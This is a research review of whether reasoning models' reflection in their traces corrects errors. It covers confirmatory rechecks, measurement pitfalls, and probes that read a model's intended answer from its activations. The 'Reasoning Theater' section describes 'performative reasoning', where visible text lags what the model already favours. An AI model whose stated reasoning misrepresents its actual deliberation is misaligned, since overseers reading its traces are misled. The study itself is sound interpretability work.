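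Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found that the first release of DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers when it checked its initial answers, and all five changes were to the formatting. QwQ, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong ones.

With more guidance, the two models often corrected errors they had previously left in place. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which one of the models had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the trace after that answer, and gave the model instructions and worked examples for a fuller kind of reflection. They asked it to look for the cause of the error, consider what would follow from a different choice, and adjust its strategy. This corrected 43 of the 62 answers. But the test included no right answers that the model could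 have changed to wrong ones, and some of the 43 might have been corrected on any second attempt.

### Training on traces with more reflection

Kang and colleagues also tested what reflection contributes as training data. They took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended in the right answer and stated it more than six times. They made six versions of each trace, the first cut after the first candidate answer and the last after the sixth, and the model that wrote the trace then supplied a final response. They fine-tuned two non-reasoning models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 28 million tokens of each version. Shorter traces fit more questions into the same number of tokens, so the version cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 questions and the version cut at the sixth covered 3,405.

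The version with the most reflection still gave the highest accuracy. With Qwen3-8B's traces, it beat the version with the least reflection by 4.05 points, averaged over the two models. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for 0.3, even though the models wrote over 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, the gain was 3.8 points, of which reflection contributed 1.15. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective traces expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which would help it get the next problem right the first time.

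These traces were unlikely to teach a model to correct itself, because the experimenters had chosen them for repeating a right answer, so Kang and colleagues ran a second experiment. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one Qwen3-8B trace with at least one corrective reflection and another in which every candidate answer was right. They varied the share of corrective traces in the training data from 0 to 100%. After training, the chance that a right candidate answer would follow a wrong one was between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend. Overall accuracy also barely changed. The result is discouraging, though a single correction in a trace of thousands of tokens may be too weak a signal to learn from.

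Reinforcement learning also improved first answers more than it increased the contribution of later reflection. MiroMind-M1-RL-7B scored 7.7 points higher on first answers than the model it started from, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3.

### Checks made along the way

Comparing candidate answers misses every check that comes before the first of them. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, looked instead at each step of traces from Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on AIME, AMC and MATH-500 problems. GPT-5 labelled the steps. Reflective steps often made up around a third of a trace or more. GPT-5 then divided them into rethinks, which change the approach, and rechecks. (The changes of strategy that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found to be rare and seldom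 helpful in small models would count as rethinks.)

Rechecks made up 40 to 58% of Qwen3-8B's reflections, and 85 to 95% of those rechecks were confirmatory. GPT-5 was told to label a recheck confirmatory unless it replaced a wrong result with a right one, so the label includes checks that missed a real error. A human expert labelled 1,000 reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them. The expert counted 54 corrective rechecks and 428 confirmatory ones, so about one in nine rechecks was corrective.

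One in nine is far more than the 2% among complete answers. The two studies use different units, so the comparison is loose, but it would make sense if checks on intermediate results had more errors to find. For another count, Long and colleagues collected about 10,000 rechecks from traces on older competition problems, and GPT-5 judged that roughly 30% had found or corrected an error. Each case in this collection was a whole episode, starting from the sentence that opened the check, and the experimenters discarded unclear cases. In the main analysis, GPT-5 labelled single steps, so one long, uneventful check could count several times, which may explain part of the gap between the two counts.

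Long and colleagues used the collection to decide which rechecks to block. When a classifier spotted the start of a recheck, the software looked up the 30 most similar past cases. If more than 80% of them had changed nothing, it inserted "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step" into the trace. When the inserted text was a weaker "No need to check", the model sometimes started the same check again and got into a loop.

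Blocking every recheck cut token use by 11 to 13% on average, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The largest cut was 20.3%, for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Selective blocking cut token use by 8 to 9% on average and 16.8% at most. With it, average accuracy rose by about half a point for Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B and fell by 0.9 points for the DeepSeek model. The rises are too small to show that less checking improves accuracy. The drop in accuracy from blocking every recheck suggests that a minority of rechecks were useful, unless the inserted sentences themselves disrupted the reasoning.

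Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, see more value in these earlier checks. They mapped the links between steps in traces by QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on mathematics, science and debating questions. The models averaged 19.1 checks of intermediate steps and 6.1 checks of a final answer per trace. When an intermediate check led the model to explicitly correct an earlier step, a judge model rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements as correct. The replacements were also more likely to feed into a correct final answer (20%, compared with 5% of the originals).

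By that judge's ratings, most of the steps that the models "corrected" were already right, but the error rate still fell from 36% to 16%. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because language models also identified the links between steps. The best of them scored 0.65 against human annotation, where 1 means finding every link and adding no false ones.

### Easy problems and hard ones

Both studies of mathematics traces report more reflection on easier problems than on harder ones. Long and colleagues found the highest proportion of reflective steps on MATH-500, the easiest of their tests, for all four models. Kang and colleagues found that six of their eight models stated more candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 than on AIME 2024. Magistral, for example, averaged 9.3 on MATH-500 and 3.9 on AIME 2024. They concluded that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty.

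Models reflect less on harder problems only when reflection is measured as a proportion of the trace or by counting answers. In tokens, all eight models reflected more on AIME than on MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1-0528 took 2,241 tokens to reach its first candidate answer on MATH-500 and then reflected for 2,194 more. On AIME 2024, it took 9,232 tokens and then reflected for 3,450. The share of reflection fell from 49% to 27% because the tokens needed to reach a first answer quadrupled, while reflection grew by a little more than half.

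Other work also finds that models write more when problems are harder. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that problems that take people longer also tend to produce longer traces. Longer traces do not necessarily contain better checking. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* finds that rumination, its term for going back over assumptions the model has already examined, increases with difficulty, and that traces on harder problems repeat more phrases word for word.

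The evidence is less clear on whether reflection is wasted on easy problems. In Kang and colleagues' data, it added more accuracy on the easier MATH-500 than on AIME 2024, although some of that may be due to formatting. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) examined the solutions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed in its traces on puzzles of adjustable size. On small puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it usually tried wrong solutions before reaching the right one, and on large puzzles it almost never found the right one. Continued reasoning helped mainly on the medium-sized puzzles, which the model could solve but not right away.

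### Traces that contain a correction

Even if most reflections change nothing, the traces that do contain a correction could still reach better answers. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, August 2026) gives the most favorable evidence on this point. It compares reasoning models with "instruct" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to write long traces. GPT-4o labelled whether each of 15,282 responses revised or corrected an earlier step. The responses came from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which accept images. Depending on the benchmark, reasoning models revised or corrected a step in 21 to 55% of responses, and instruct models in 3 to 15%.

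Models make more slips on hard questions, so comparing responses with and without corrections across different questions would confuse the effect of correction with that of difficulty. Nyandwi and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-4B-Thinking answer each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times and compared its traces on the same problem. For 132 problems, some of the eight traces contained a self-correction and others did not. On these problems, the accuracy of traces with a self-correction was 26.7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 20.3 to 33.4). The difference was 7.8 points for the instruct version of the model. The reasoning model's traces with and without expressions of doubt differed in accuracy by less than one point.

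This is consistent with the counts of confirmatory reflections. A trace with thirty checks that change nothing and one good correction counts here as containing self-correction, and that correction can come long before the first candidate answer.

Nyandwi and colleagues also measured how often a response reached the right answer even though GPT-4o had found a failure in it, such as an invalid inference or a misreading of the question. They call this the recovery rate, but it does not measure how often revision corrects a wrong answer, because a response with faulty reasoning may never have stated one. The table also gives the share of all responses that GPT-4o labelled lucky guesses, meaning right answers with wrong reasoning.

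| Benchmark | Right despite a failure: reasoning models (%) | Right despite a failure: instruct models (%) | Lucky guesses: reasoning models (%) | Lucky guesses: instruct models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles (visual logic) | 23.0 | 8.4 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 17.8 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 16.8 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9 | 47.5 | 11.9 | 27.0 |
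| MMMU (academic questions with images) | 32.9 | 33.8 | 11.5 | 18.3 |
| LogiQA2 (logical reasoning) | 11.1 | 24.5 | 4.4 | 11.8 |

On three benchmarks, reasoning models were two to three times as likely as instruct models to reach the right answer after a failure. On two others there was almost no difference, and on LogiQA2 the instruct models were more than twice as likely to recover. Better recovery did not always lead to a higher score. On MMLU-Pro, the reasoning models also made more logical errors, and both groups scored about 51%.

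The lucky guesses make these figures hard to interpret. They count as a type of failure but are correct by definition, so each one raises the recovery rate. On all six benchmarks, the group with more lucky guesses also had the higher recovery rate. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore be bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Among responses with a detected failure, those that contained a self-correction were right 39 points more often than those that did not.

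These findings are correlational, as Nyandwi and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing traces on the same question removes differences in difficulty, but a trace that is already going well may be more likely both to include a successful correction and to reach the right answer. GPT-4o could also see the correct answer while labelling, which may have made it more likely to identify a correction in a response that ended correctly.

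The association was weaker in larger reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL. On MathVista, the accuracy difference between responses with and without self-correction fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion. The difference was still 14.1 points in the visible responses of seven frontier models to graduate-level science questions. Chen and colleagues likewise found that steps in which the model monitors its own reasoning were associated with correct answers in MiniMax-M2, but not in the earlier models they had studied. None of these three comparisons held the question constant.

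In their only experiment that changed the model's behavior directly, Nyandwi and colleagues told Qwen3-4B-Thinking to express doubt at every step. The share of MATH-500 responses with expressed doubt rose from 55.0% to 97.6%, but accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 46.3%. With a different prompt, they told the model to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the relevant body of knowledge and notice missing information. Compared with no special prompt, this raised accuracy to 90.6% on MATH-500 and 62.0% on the MMLU-Pro questions, and the model expressed doubt less often on MATH-500. Each prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of doubt.

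## Why simple counts of corrections can mislead

Kang and colleagues report that corrective reflections usually make up less than 2% of the total. That share depends as much on how often reasoning models were right before they checked their work as on how well they check it.

### Few errors to correct

Dividing corrections by all reflections makes checking look less effective than it is, and the distortion grows with the model's accuracy. Suppose a model reflects on 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and corrects 20 of the wrong ones. Only 2% of its reflections are corrective, but it corrected 20% of its wrong answers. A weaker model that reflects on 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, and corrects 50 of the wrong ones, has a higher share of corrective reflections (5%) even though it corrects a smaller share of its wrong answers (10%).

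The same division can hide failures, because the confirmatory total combines correct answers that the model kept with wrong answers that it should have changed. A trace that states a wrong answer five times and then recovers still contributes four confirmatory reflections and only one corrective one.

Kang and colleagues report figures that give a rough recovery rate for Qwen3-8B. The model scored 80.9% when their software stopped it at its first candidate answer, and 84.7% when it was left to finish. So 19.1% of the first answers were wrong, and later reasoning reduced that by 3.8 points, or about a fifth. This is a net figure, because it subtracts any right answers that later reasoning spoiled from the wrong ones it repaired. If later reasoning spoiled 1% of the right answers, it must have repaired about 24% of the wrong ones.

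But the stopping detector can stop too early, which makes later reasoning look more useful than it was, or too late, which makes the estimate too low because some repairs have already happened. The alternative is to use the candidate answers that another language model picked out of the finished traces. The table gives the net share of wrong first answers that later reasoning fixed, calculated both ways.

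| Test | Stopping at the first answer (%) | Extracting the first answer afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19 | 2 |
| AIME 2025 | 17 | 9 |
| AMC | 30 | 14 |
| MATH-500 | 54 | 67 |
| Olympiad Bench | 14 | 28 |
| From the average accuracies | 20 | 19 |

The averages agree closely, partly because the gaps on individual tests happen to cancel out. "About a fifth" is a fair summary for this model across the five tests, but the figures for single tests are too unstable to use.

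### Repairs before the first answer

If a model writes 17 × 4 = 58, changes it to 68 and then states 408, a count that starts at the first candidate answer misses the correction and records 408 as right on the first try. Such counts therefore understate self-correction, by an amount that can't be determined from the answers alone.

Liao and colleagues, in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, cut each trace much earlier, where the model first wrote "Alternatively". They made the model answer at once and compared this early answer with the one it gave after its full trace. They sampled 64 traces for each AIME problem from 2024 and 2025, leaving out problems that a model always or never solved. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished with the right answer in 79.7% of the traces whose early answer was right, but in only 39.7% of those whose early answer was wrong. For Qwen3-8B the figures were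 68.5% and 56.7%.

Liao and colleagues take the drop as a sign that people overrate self-correction. But in the same data, Qwen3-8B finishes correctly in more than half of the traces with a wrong early answer, far above one fifth. Both readings have the same problem, which is that an early answer can be wrong simply because the model has not done enough of the work yet. In their example of an incorrect first step, the model is counting ways to color a 2 × 2 grid. It works out that there are 12 line segments and considers treating the problem as a graph, but has not yet reached any answer. Solving the problem from there is mostly ordinary progress, so this method overstates recovery from errors.

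In their second experiment, they planted a definite error. They took the closing write-up of a successful solution, deleted the sentences that gave away the answer, and changed the remaining answer by 1 or 10. They put this at the start of a new trace, followed by "Alternatively", and let the model continue. The seven models reached the right answer at rates from 28.5% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) to 85.8% (the 32-billion-parameter version). Qwen3-8B reached it 37.0% of the time, though it did so only 71.4% of the time when the planted answer was right.

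Every trace here contains an error, so the base rate is no longer a problem. However, recovery is probably easier than in ordinary use. The working above the altered number was still correct, and the word "Alternatively" prompts another approach. Each problem also had a successful solution to start from, whereas a model's natural errors cluster on problems it finds hard.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) describes a way to measure progress in a trace before it states a candidate answer. The researchers cut traces from a small distilled DeepSeek-R1 model roughly every 1,000 tokens and at each "Wait", then made the model answer immediately, 100 times from each cut. The share of right answers estimates the model's chance of success at that point, and a rise from one "Wait" to the next means the text in between helped. That text usually contains new work as well as checking, so the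 rise can't be attributed to correction alone.

### Doubt goes with difficulty

Models reflect more when they are uncertain, which is also when they are more likely to be wrong. A hypothetical model attempts an easy problem and a hard one 100 times each, and reflection has no effect on its accuracy on either. It is right 90% of the time on the easy problem, where it reflects at length in 10 attempts, and 30% of the time on the hard one, where it does so in 60. When the two problems are combined, 27 of the 70 reflective attempts are right (39%), compared with 93 of the other 130 (72%). Reflection therefore appears to lower accuracy by 33 percentage points, even though it has no effect.

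Comparing traces with and without reflection on the same problem removes this illusion. In the example, the difference on each problem is zero. Nyandwi and colleagues found that, across all their text-only models and tests, responses that expressed doubt were right 13.9 points less often than the rest, but this gap disappeared in their same-question comparison for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The two figures cover different sets of models, so difficulty may not explain the whole change. In Liao and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, the gap between traces with right and wrong early answers also shrinks, from about 12 points to about 5, once the problems are grouped into three bands by difficulty. For the DeepSeek model, the gap stays between 33 and 43 points in every band, so difficulty cannot account for it.

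Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest study comparing traces on the same question, *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They drew 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models, on 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. A language model labelled each passage as progress or review, which covered reading, checking, restating or undoing earlier material. They then subtracted each question's average from both the share of review and the accuracy, and correlated the differences. For most models, traces with more review than usual for that question were less likely to be right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in mathematics.

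This holds the question constant but not the course of the trace. A trace that takes a wrong turn early has more to go back over, so review can accompany failure without causing it. Feng and colleagues also selected the trace with the least review out of 64 (for Claude, the most), found that this raised accuracy for most models on AIME 2025, and presented it as causal evidence. But this selection could raise accuracy even if the amount of review were only a symptom of how the reasoning was going. Their editing experiment is more persuasive. They deleted the first abandoned line of reasoning from failed DeepSeek-R1 traces and had the model continue from there. It succeeded 29.4% of the time, against 20.9% with the abandoned text left in. This suggests that failed attempts are part of the problem and that review is one sign of them.

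Selection can also make reflection look more useful than it is, and it may have contributed to the 26.7-point advantage that Nyandwi and colleagues found for traces with a self-correction. Their finding doesn't contradict that of Feng and colleagues, because Nyandwi's label required the model to revise a step, while Feng's "review" also includes looking back at earlier steps without changing them. Neither comparison covers questions that a model always or never gets right.

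### Deciding what counts as a check

The simplest way to find reflection is to search for keywords. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the instances its keyword list detected in DeepSeek-R1 outputs, so the count was in effect a count of that word. *ReflCtrl* (2025) uses four keywords and notes that they miss "Hold on, is that right?" as well as rechecks with no signal phrase. Longer lists overcount. Those in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) include "but", "maybe" and "however", which also appear in sentences where the model isn't checking anything. Liao and colleagues counted about 172 uses of "but" per question by gpt-oss-20b and about 60 of "wait", so the total depends heavily on which words are included.

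Word counts also depend on the text a model learned from. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou et al., 2026) traced "wait" through the training of open models. Reinforcement learning raised Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's score on MATH-500 from 10.8% to 91.4%, yet the model wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. (The starting score was low partly because of the prompt format.) OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which unlike Open-Reasoner-Zero learned from reasoning traces, tends to open sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Counting keywords would be a poor way to judge which of the two checks its work.

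Even phrases that admit a mistake are weak evidence of recovery. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) presents a training method and, as a sign that it works, reports that the trained model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times on AIME 2024 problems, compared with 60 for the comparison model. A model might write this more often because it catches more errors, makes more errors, or has picked up the phrase.

Language models used as judges can take context into account, but they have their own biases. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4.1's labels with human labels for sentences from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to SAT mathematics questions. The human labellers classed about 20% of the test sentences as verification, while GPT-4.1 classed about 28% that way. Most of the excess came from sentences that the humans had classed as analysis or calculation.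 Such errors inflate the number of checks, which makes the corrective share look too small.

High overall agreement does not rule out such errors. If 10% of steps contain a correction, a judge that never reports one agrees with a perfect labeller 90% of the time. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

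Kappa corrects for chance, so a judge that agrees with another no more often than chance would predict scores zero. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with three other judges, average agreement across all behaviors was 84 to 89%, but kappa was only 0.46 to 0.56. For self-correction, kappa ranged from 0.53 to 0.82, depending on the other judge. Kou and colleagues found a more serious fault in their data, where an automated judge could reverse the trend in revision that human labels showed. Such a judge can therefore get the direction of a change wrong as well as its size.

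Studies also divide traces differently:

| Study | Unit | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Text between two candidate answers | Everything after the first candidate |
| Long and colleagues | One line | Explicit comment on the model's own reasoning |
| Feng and colleagues | A chunk that starts at a signal phrase | Going back over earlier material |
| Li and colleagues | A paragraph or a sentence | A paragraph that checks a solution, or a sentence that judges correctness |
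| Nyandwi and colleagues | The whole response | Any revision of an earlier step |

Suppose a model writes "Let me check" on one line, divides 398 by 24 on the next, and writes "so something is wrong" on a third. Long and colleagues' rule labels the first and third lines reflective and the division an ordinary calculation, even though the division is the actual test. Feng and colleagues' method would probably treat all three lines as one piece of review. Kang and colleagues would count a reflection only if the model had already stated an answer and later stated another. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), the judges see each step in isolation, so they can't tell whether "17 × 4 = 68" is a first calculation or a repair. Percentages based on these methods are therefore hard to compare across studies, even when they concern the same model.

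### Which tasks and which models

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check a short answer against a key. Even within mathematics, the amount of verification varies with the problems. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, found that Qwen3-32B, in reasoning mode, spent 10.5% of its tokens on verification in olympiad-level problems and 55.9% in grade-school ones. Essays, legal arguments and open-ended research contain fewer results that a model can recompute, and we can't use these studies to estimate how often it would correct itself there.

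Researchers need the raw trace, so they have mostly studied open-weight models, which are often small and mostly from 2025. Feng and colleagues could include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini because their reasoning was accessible, but many commercial models show only a final response. Li, Fan and colleagues analyzed such responses from o1-mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Exploration took up 1% or less of the text, compared with 9 to 14% in open reasoning models, and verification took up 4 to 7%, compared with 9 to 12%. The visible text looked like the output of non-reasoning models. Counting only the checks in that text would badly understate how much these models check, because they presumably do so in their hidden reasoning.

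The base-rate problem is worse with newer models. In Kou and colleagues' runs, Qwen3.8-27B solved 96.4% of MATH-500, or all but about 18 of the 500 problems. It also writes "wait" less than a third as often as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which solved 89.5%.

### A sounder count

A useful report would give the number of right and wrong results before each check, and how many of each were right or wrong afterwards. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write its reasoning, then a judgement of whether that reasoning is reliable, then a final answer, and verifies the draft and final answers separately. It also distinguishes false endorsement, where the model accepts a wrong draft, from false rejection, where it doubts a right one. With this format, a reader could calculate the recovery rate, the harm rate and the net gain from counts of right and wrong answers at both stages.

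The report would apply the same accounting to intermediate results, so that it includes repairs made before the first answer, and would define where one check ends and the next begins. It would include several traces per question. People who cannot see the final answer would label a sample, and the report would show how often the judge missed corrections or marked ones that weren't there, separately from its overall agreement.

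Natural traces rarely come with a full list of their errors, so planted errors are a useful supplement, provided that the experimenters also test clean text. Kou and colleagues make two copies of a partial solution, put an arithmetic error in one, and record whether the model writes "wait" or a similar word within the next two sentences. They combine the hit rate on the faulty copies with the false-alarm rate on the clean ones:

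d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, and d′ is zero if the model reacts equally often to both copies. A model that writes "wait" after 60% of planted errors and 50% of clean passages has a d′ of 0.25. A model that writes it after 40% of planted errors and 10% of clean passages has a d′ of 1.03, so it is a much better detector even though it writes "wait" less often.

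## Checking after the model has settled on an answer

A recheck can change the answer only if the model hasn't already settled on one. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate where in a trace the answer becomes fixed, and then looked at what the model writes afterwards. If a model settles on the answer 408 and then double-checks it for another page, that page may be performative verification.

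### Estimating when the answer is fixed

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, March 2026) compares three methods for predicting a model's final answer, right or wrong, from the beginning of its reasoning trace. It tests them on two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (the May 2025 version) and GPT-OSS 120B, using four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up test of academic knowledge, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions.

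One method is to train a probe, which combines the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally for each token) across all the text so far and outputs a probability for each answer option. Boppana and colleagues trained one on MMLU traces cut at random points. For DeepSeek-R1, it predicted the model's final answer 88.0% of the time, averaged over positions in the trace. A simpler probe that used one token's activations at a time was right 31.9% of the time. A probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%, about chance, which suggests that the main probe was detecting information already in the activations rather than computing the answers itself.

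Forced answering requires no training. The software cuts the trace short, inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, writes the start of the answer, and compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters.

The remaining method uses only the text. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and named the option the first model seemed to be heading for, or answered "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. It was told not to solve the question or count a neutral review of the options as evidence.

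Suppose that a tenth of the way through a trace, the probe and the forced answer both give B, which is also the final answer, while the reader finds only a list of options under discussion. Boppana and colleagues call this mismatch performative reasoning. It shows that the text doesn't reveal how strongly the model already favours B, though part of the mismatch will come from the reader's instruction to be cautious. The remaining text may still be useful, since a model can favour B and still need to check it.

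### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, and the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. To quantify the difference, Boppana and colleagues measured how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace and subtracted one slope from the other. A value near zero means that both methods improved at about the same rate as the text went on.

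| Model | Test | Probe against reader | Forced answering against reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very sharp for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS scored about half as high on the hard test as on the easy one, so much of its reasoning on hard questions would still count as performative. The measure captures how much the reader catches up during the trace, not how large the gap is, so a reader who stayed equally far behind throughout would score zero. The probe was also weaker on GPQA-Diamond because Boppana and colleagues had trained it only on MMLU, but forced answering, which requires no training, gave the same pattern.

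Smaller models looked less performative on MMLU. Average probe accuracy fell from 88.0% for the full DeepSeek-R1 to 73.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its traces and 55.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. A large model can often recall a fact that a small one has to reason its way to.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B to answer after every sentence of their reasoning traces on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence and then stayed high, even though the model often went on to hedge and recheck. The jump typically came after 13 to 23% of the tokens for Gemma and 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, and its timing depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task.

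The two results may be compatible. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could answer the question correctly without reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text on those questions. Difficulty may matter less among questions that do need reasoning.

In a similar count, *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41 to 52% of five models' reasoning tokens came after the first point where a trial answer matched the final one. This probably overstates how early the models settled, because a model can reach an answer, abandon it and later return to it.

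### Changes of course in confident traces

One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned one option more than 90% confidence before DeepSeek-R1 had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, during which the probe's confidence did not change.

Boppana and colleagues called a trace highly confident if the probe gave the final answer at least 90% throughout. On MMLU, 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces (41%) and 124 of 514 GPT-OSS traces (24%) were highly confident. They then had Gemini mark each step where the model backtracked, had a sudden realization or reconsidered earlier reasoning. If these steps were only a stylistic habit, they should be as common in highly confident traces as in the others.

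Changes of course were less common in confident traces. DeepSeek-R1 made 0.020 per step in those traces and 0.045 in the rest, or about one every 50 steps compared with one every 22. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. This is decent evidence that changes of course tend to accompany real uncertainty.

The finding is weaker than the paper's abstract claims, which is that turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe finds large shifts in belief. Confident traces still contained turns at nearly half the usual rate. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of 0.038 per step implies that confident traces supplied roughly 28% of the steps and 15% of the turns. The comparison group was also broader than the abstract suggests, because it contained every trace that was not confident throughout, including any in which confidence rose without a large shift.

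More importantly for self-correction, the count left out most rechecks. The prompt limited Gemini to flagging "genuine course changes", so a passage that recalculates 340 + 68, gets 408 again and moves on would not count. The finding that turns track uncertainty therefore provides little evidence about confirmatory reflections, which were by far the most common kind in Kang and colleagues' traces.

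Boppana and colleagues also tested whether turns happen within ten steps of a shift of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's probability for the leading option. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often after such a shift as at other times, as we would expect if the text reported an internal change. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. With GPT-OSS, turns seemed to come before shifts, as if writing the doubt had caused the change. The results varied substantially with the window length and threshold, and the researchers concluded that there was no consistent local relationship. Turns are therefore linked to uncertainty at the level of whole traces, but the evidence that any particular "wait" marks a change of mind is mixed.

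### Stopping when the probe is confident

If later text adds nothing, ending the trace early should cost nothing. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe gave some option enough probability, and used the probe's choice as the answer. With a threshold of 95% on MMLU, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. With a threshold of 80% on GPQA-Diamond, it saved 50% and again kept 97%. (The abstract quotes savings of up to 80% and 30% on the two tests but gives no thresholds for them.)

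These savings are large, especially on the hard test, where the reasoning was supposed to be genuine. The missing 3% also matters, since it probably includes answers the model would have corrected later and may include cases where the probe misread the model's choice.

### Reading whether an answer is right

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked in models' activations for an indication of whether an answer the model had reached was correct. They took traces from QwQ-32B and five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and split them at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check". They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the answer stated in each piece and compare it with the answer key. They then trained a small probe to predict, from the activations at the end of a piece, whether its answer was right.

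For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH competition problems, the probe had an AUC of 0.84, meaning it had an 84% chance of rating a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Its probabilities were well calibrated, with an average error of about 3 percentage points. It could predict correctness to some extent before the model had stated the answer. The same kind of probe worked much worse on a non-reasoning model from the same family.

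The signal did not carry over to every type of problem. A probe trained on grade-school mathematics had an AUC of 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on logic questions, which is close to chance. On AIME problems, its probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points on average. The activations may contain cues that correlate with correct answers on a particular kind of problem, rather than a general signal of correctness.

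Zhang and colleagues used the MATH probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B at the first answer whose probe score reached a set threshold. A threshold of 0.9 left accuracy unchanged at 88.6% and saved 19% of the tokens. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24%, with accuracy at 88.2%. Stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same token usage.

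They conclude that reasoning models encode whether they are right but fail to use this information. The first claim is well supported, at least for mathematics. The second is less certain, because the probe learned how to convert activations into a probability from around a thousand problems with known answers, and the model did not have that help. The activations could contain the information even if the model has no way to use it to decide when to stop.

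### Why a confident model might keep checking

Even a model that could read its own chance of being right would need another number to decide whether to stop. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, distinguish the probability π that an answer given now would be right from the probability Φ that the final answer will be right if the model continues. If each further token costs λ, the value of continuing is

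Φ − π − λ × (expected number of further tokens)

Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in one and a 25% chance in the other. The model should stop in the first case and continue in the second, even though a forecast of the final result is the same for both. A high probability π that the current answer is right isn't enough to justify stopping either. If π is 90% and a check would raise the chance of success to 91%, the check is worth making if there is no penalty for using more tokens.

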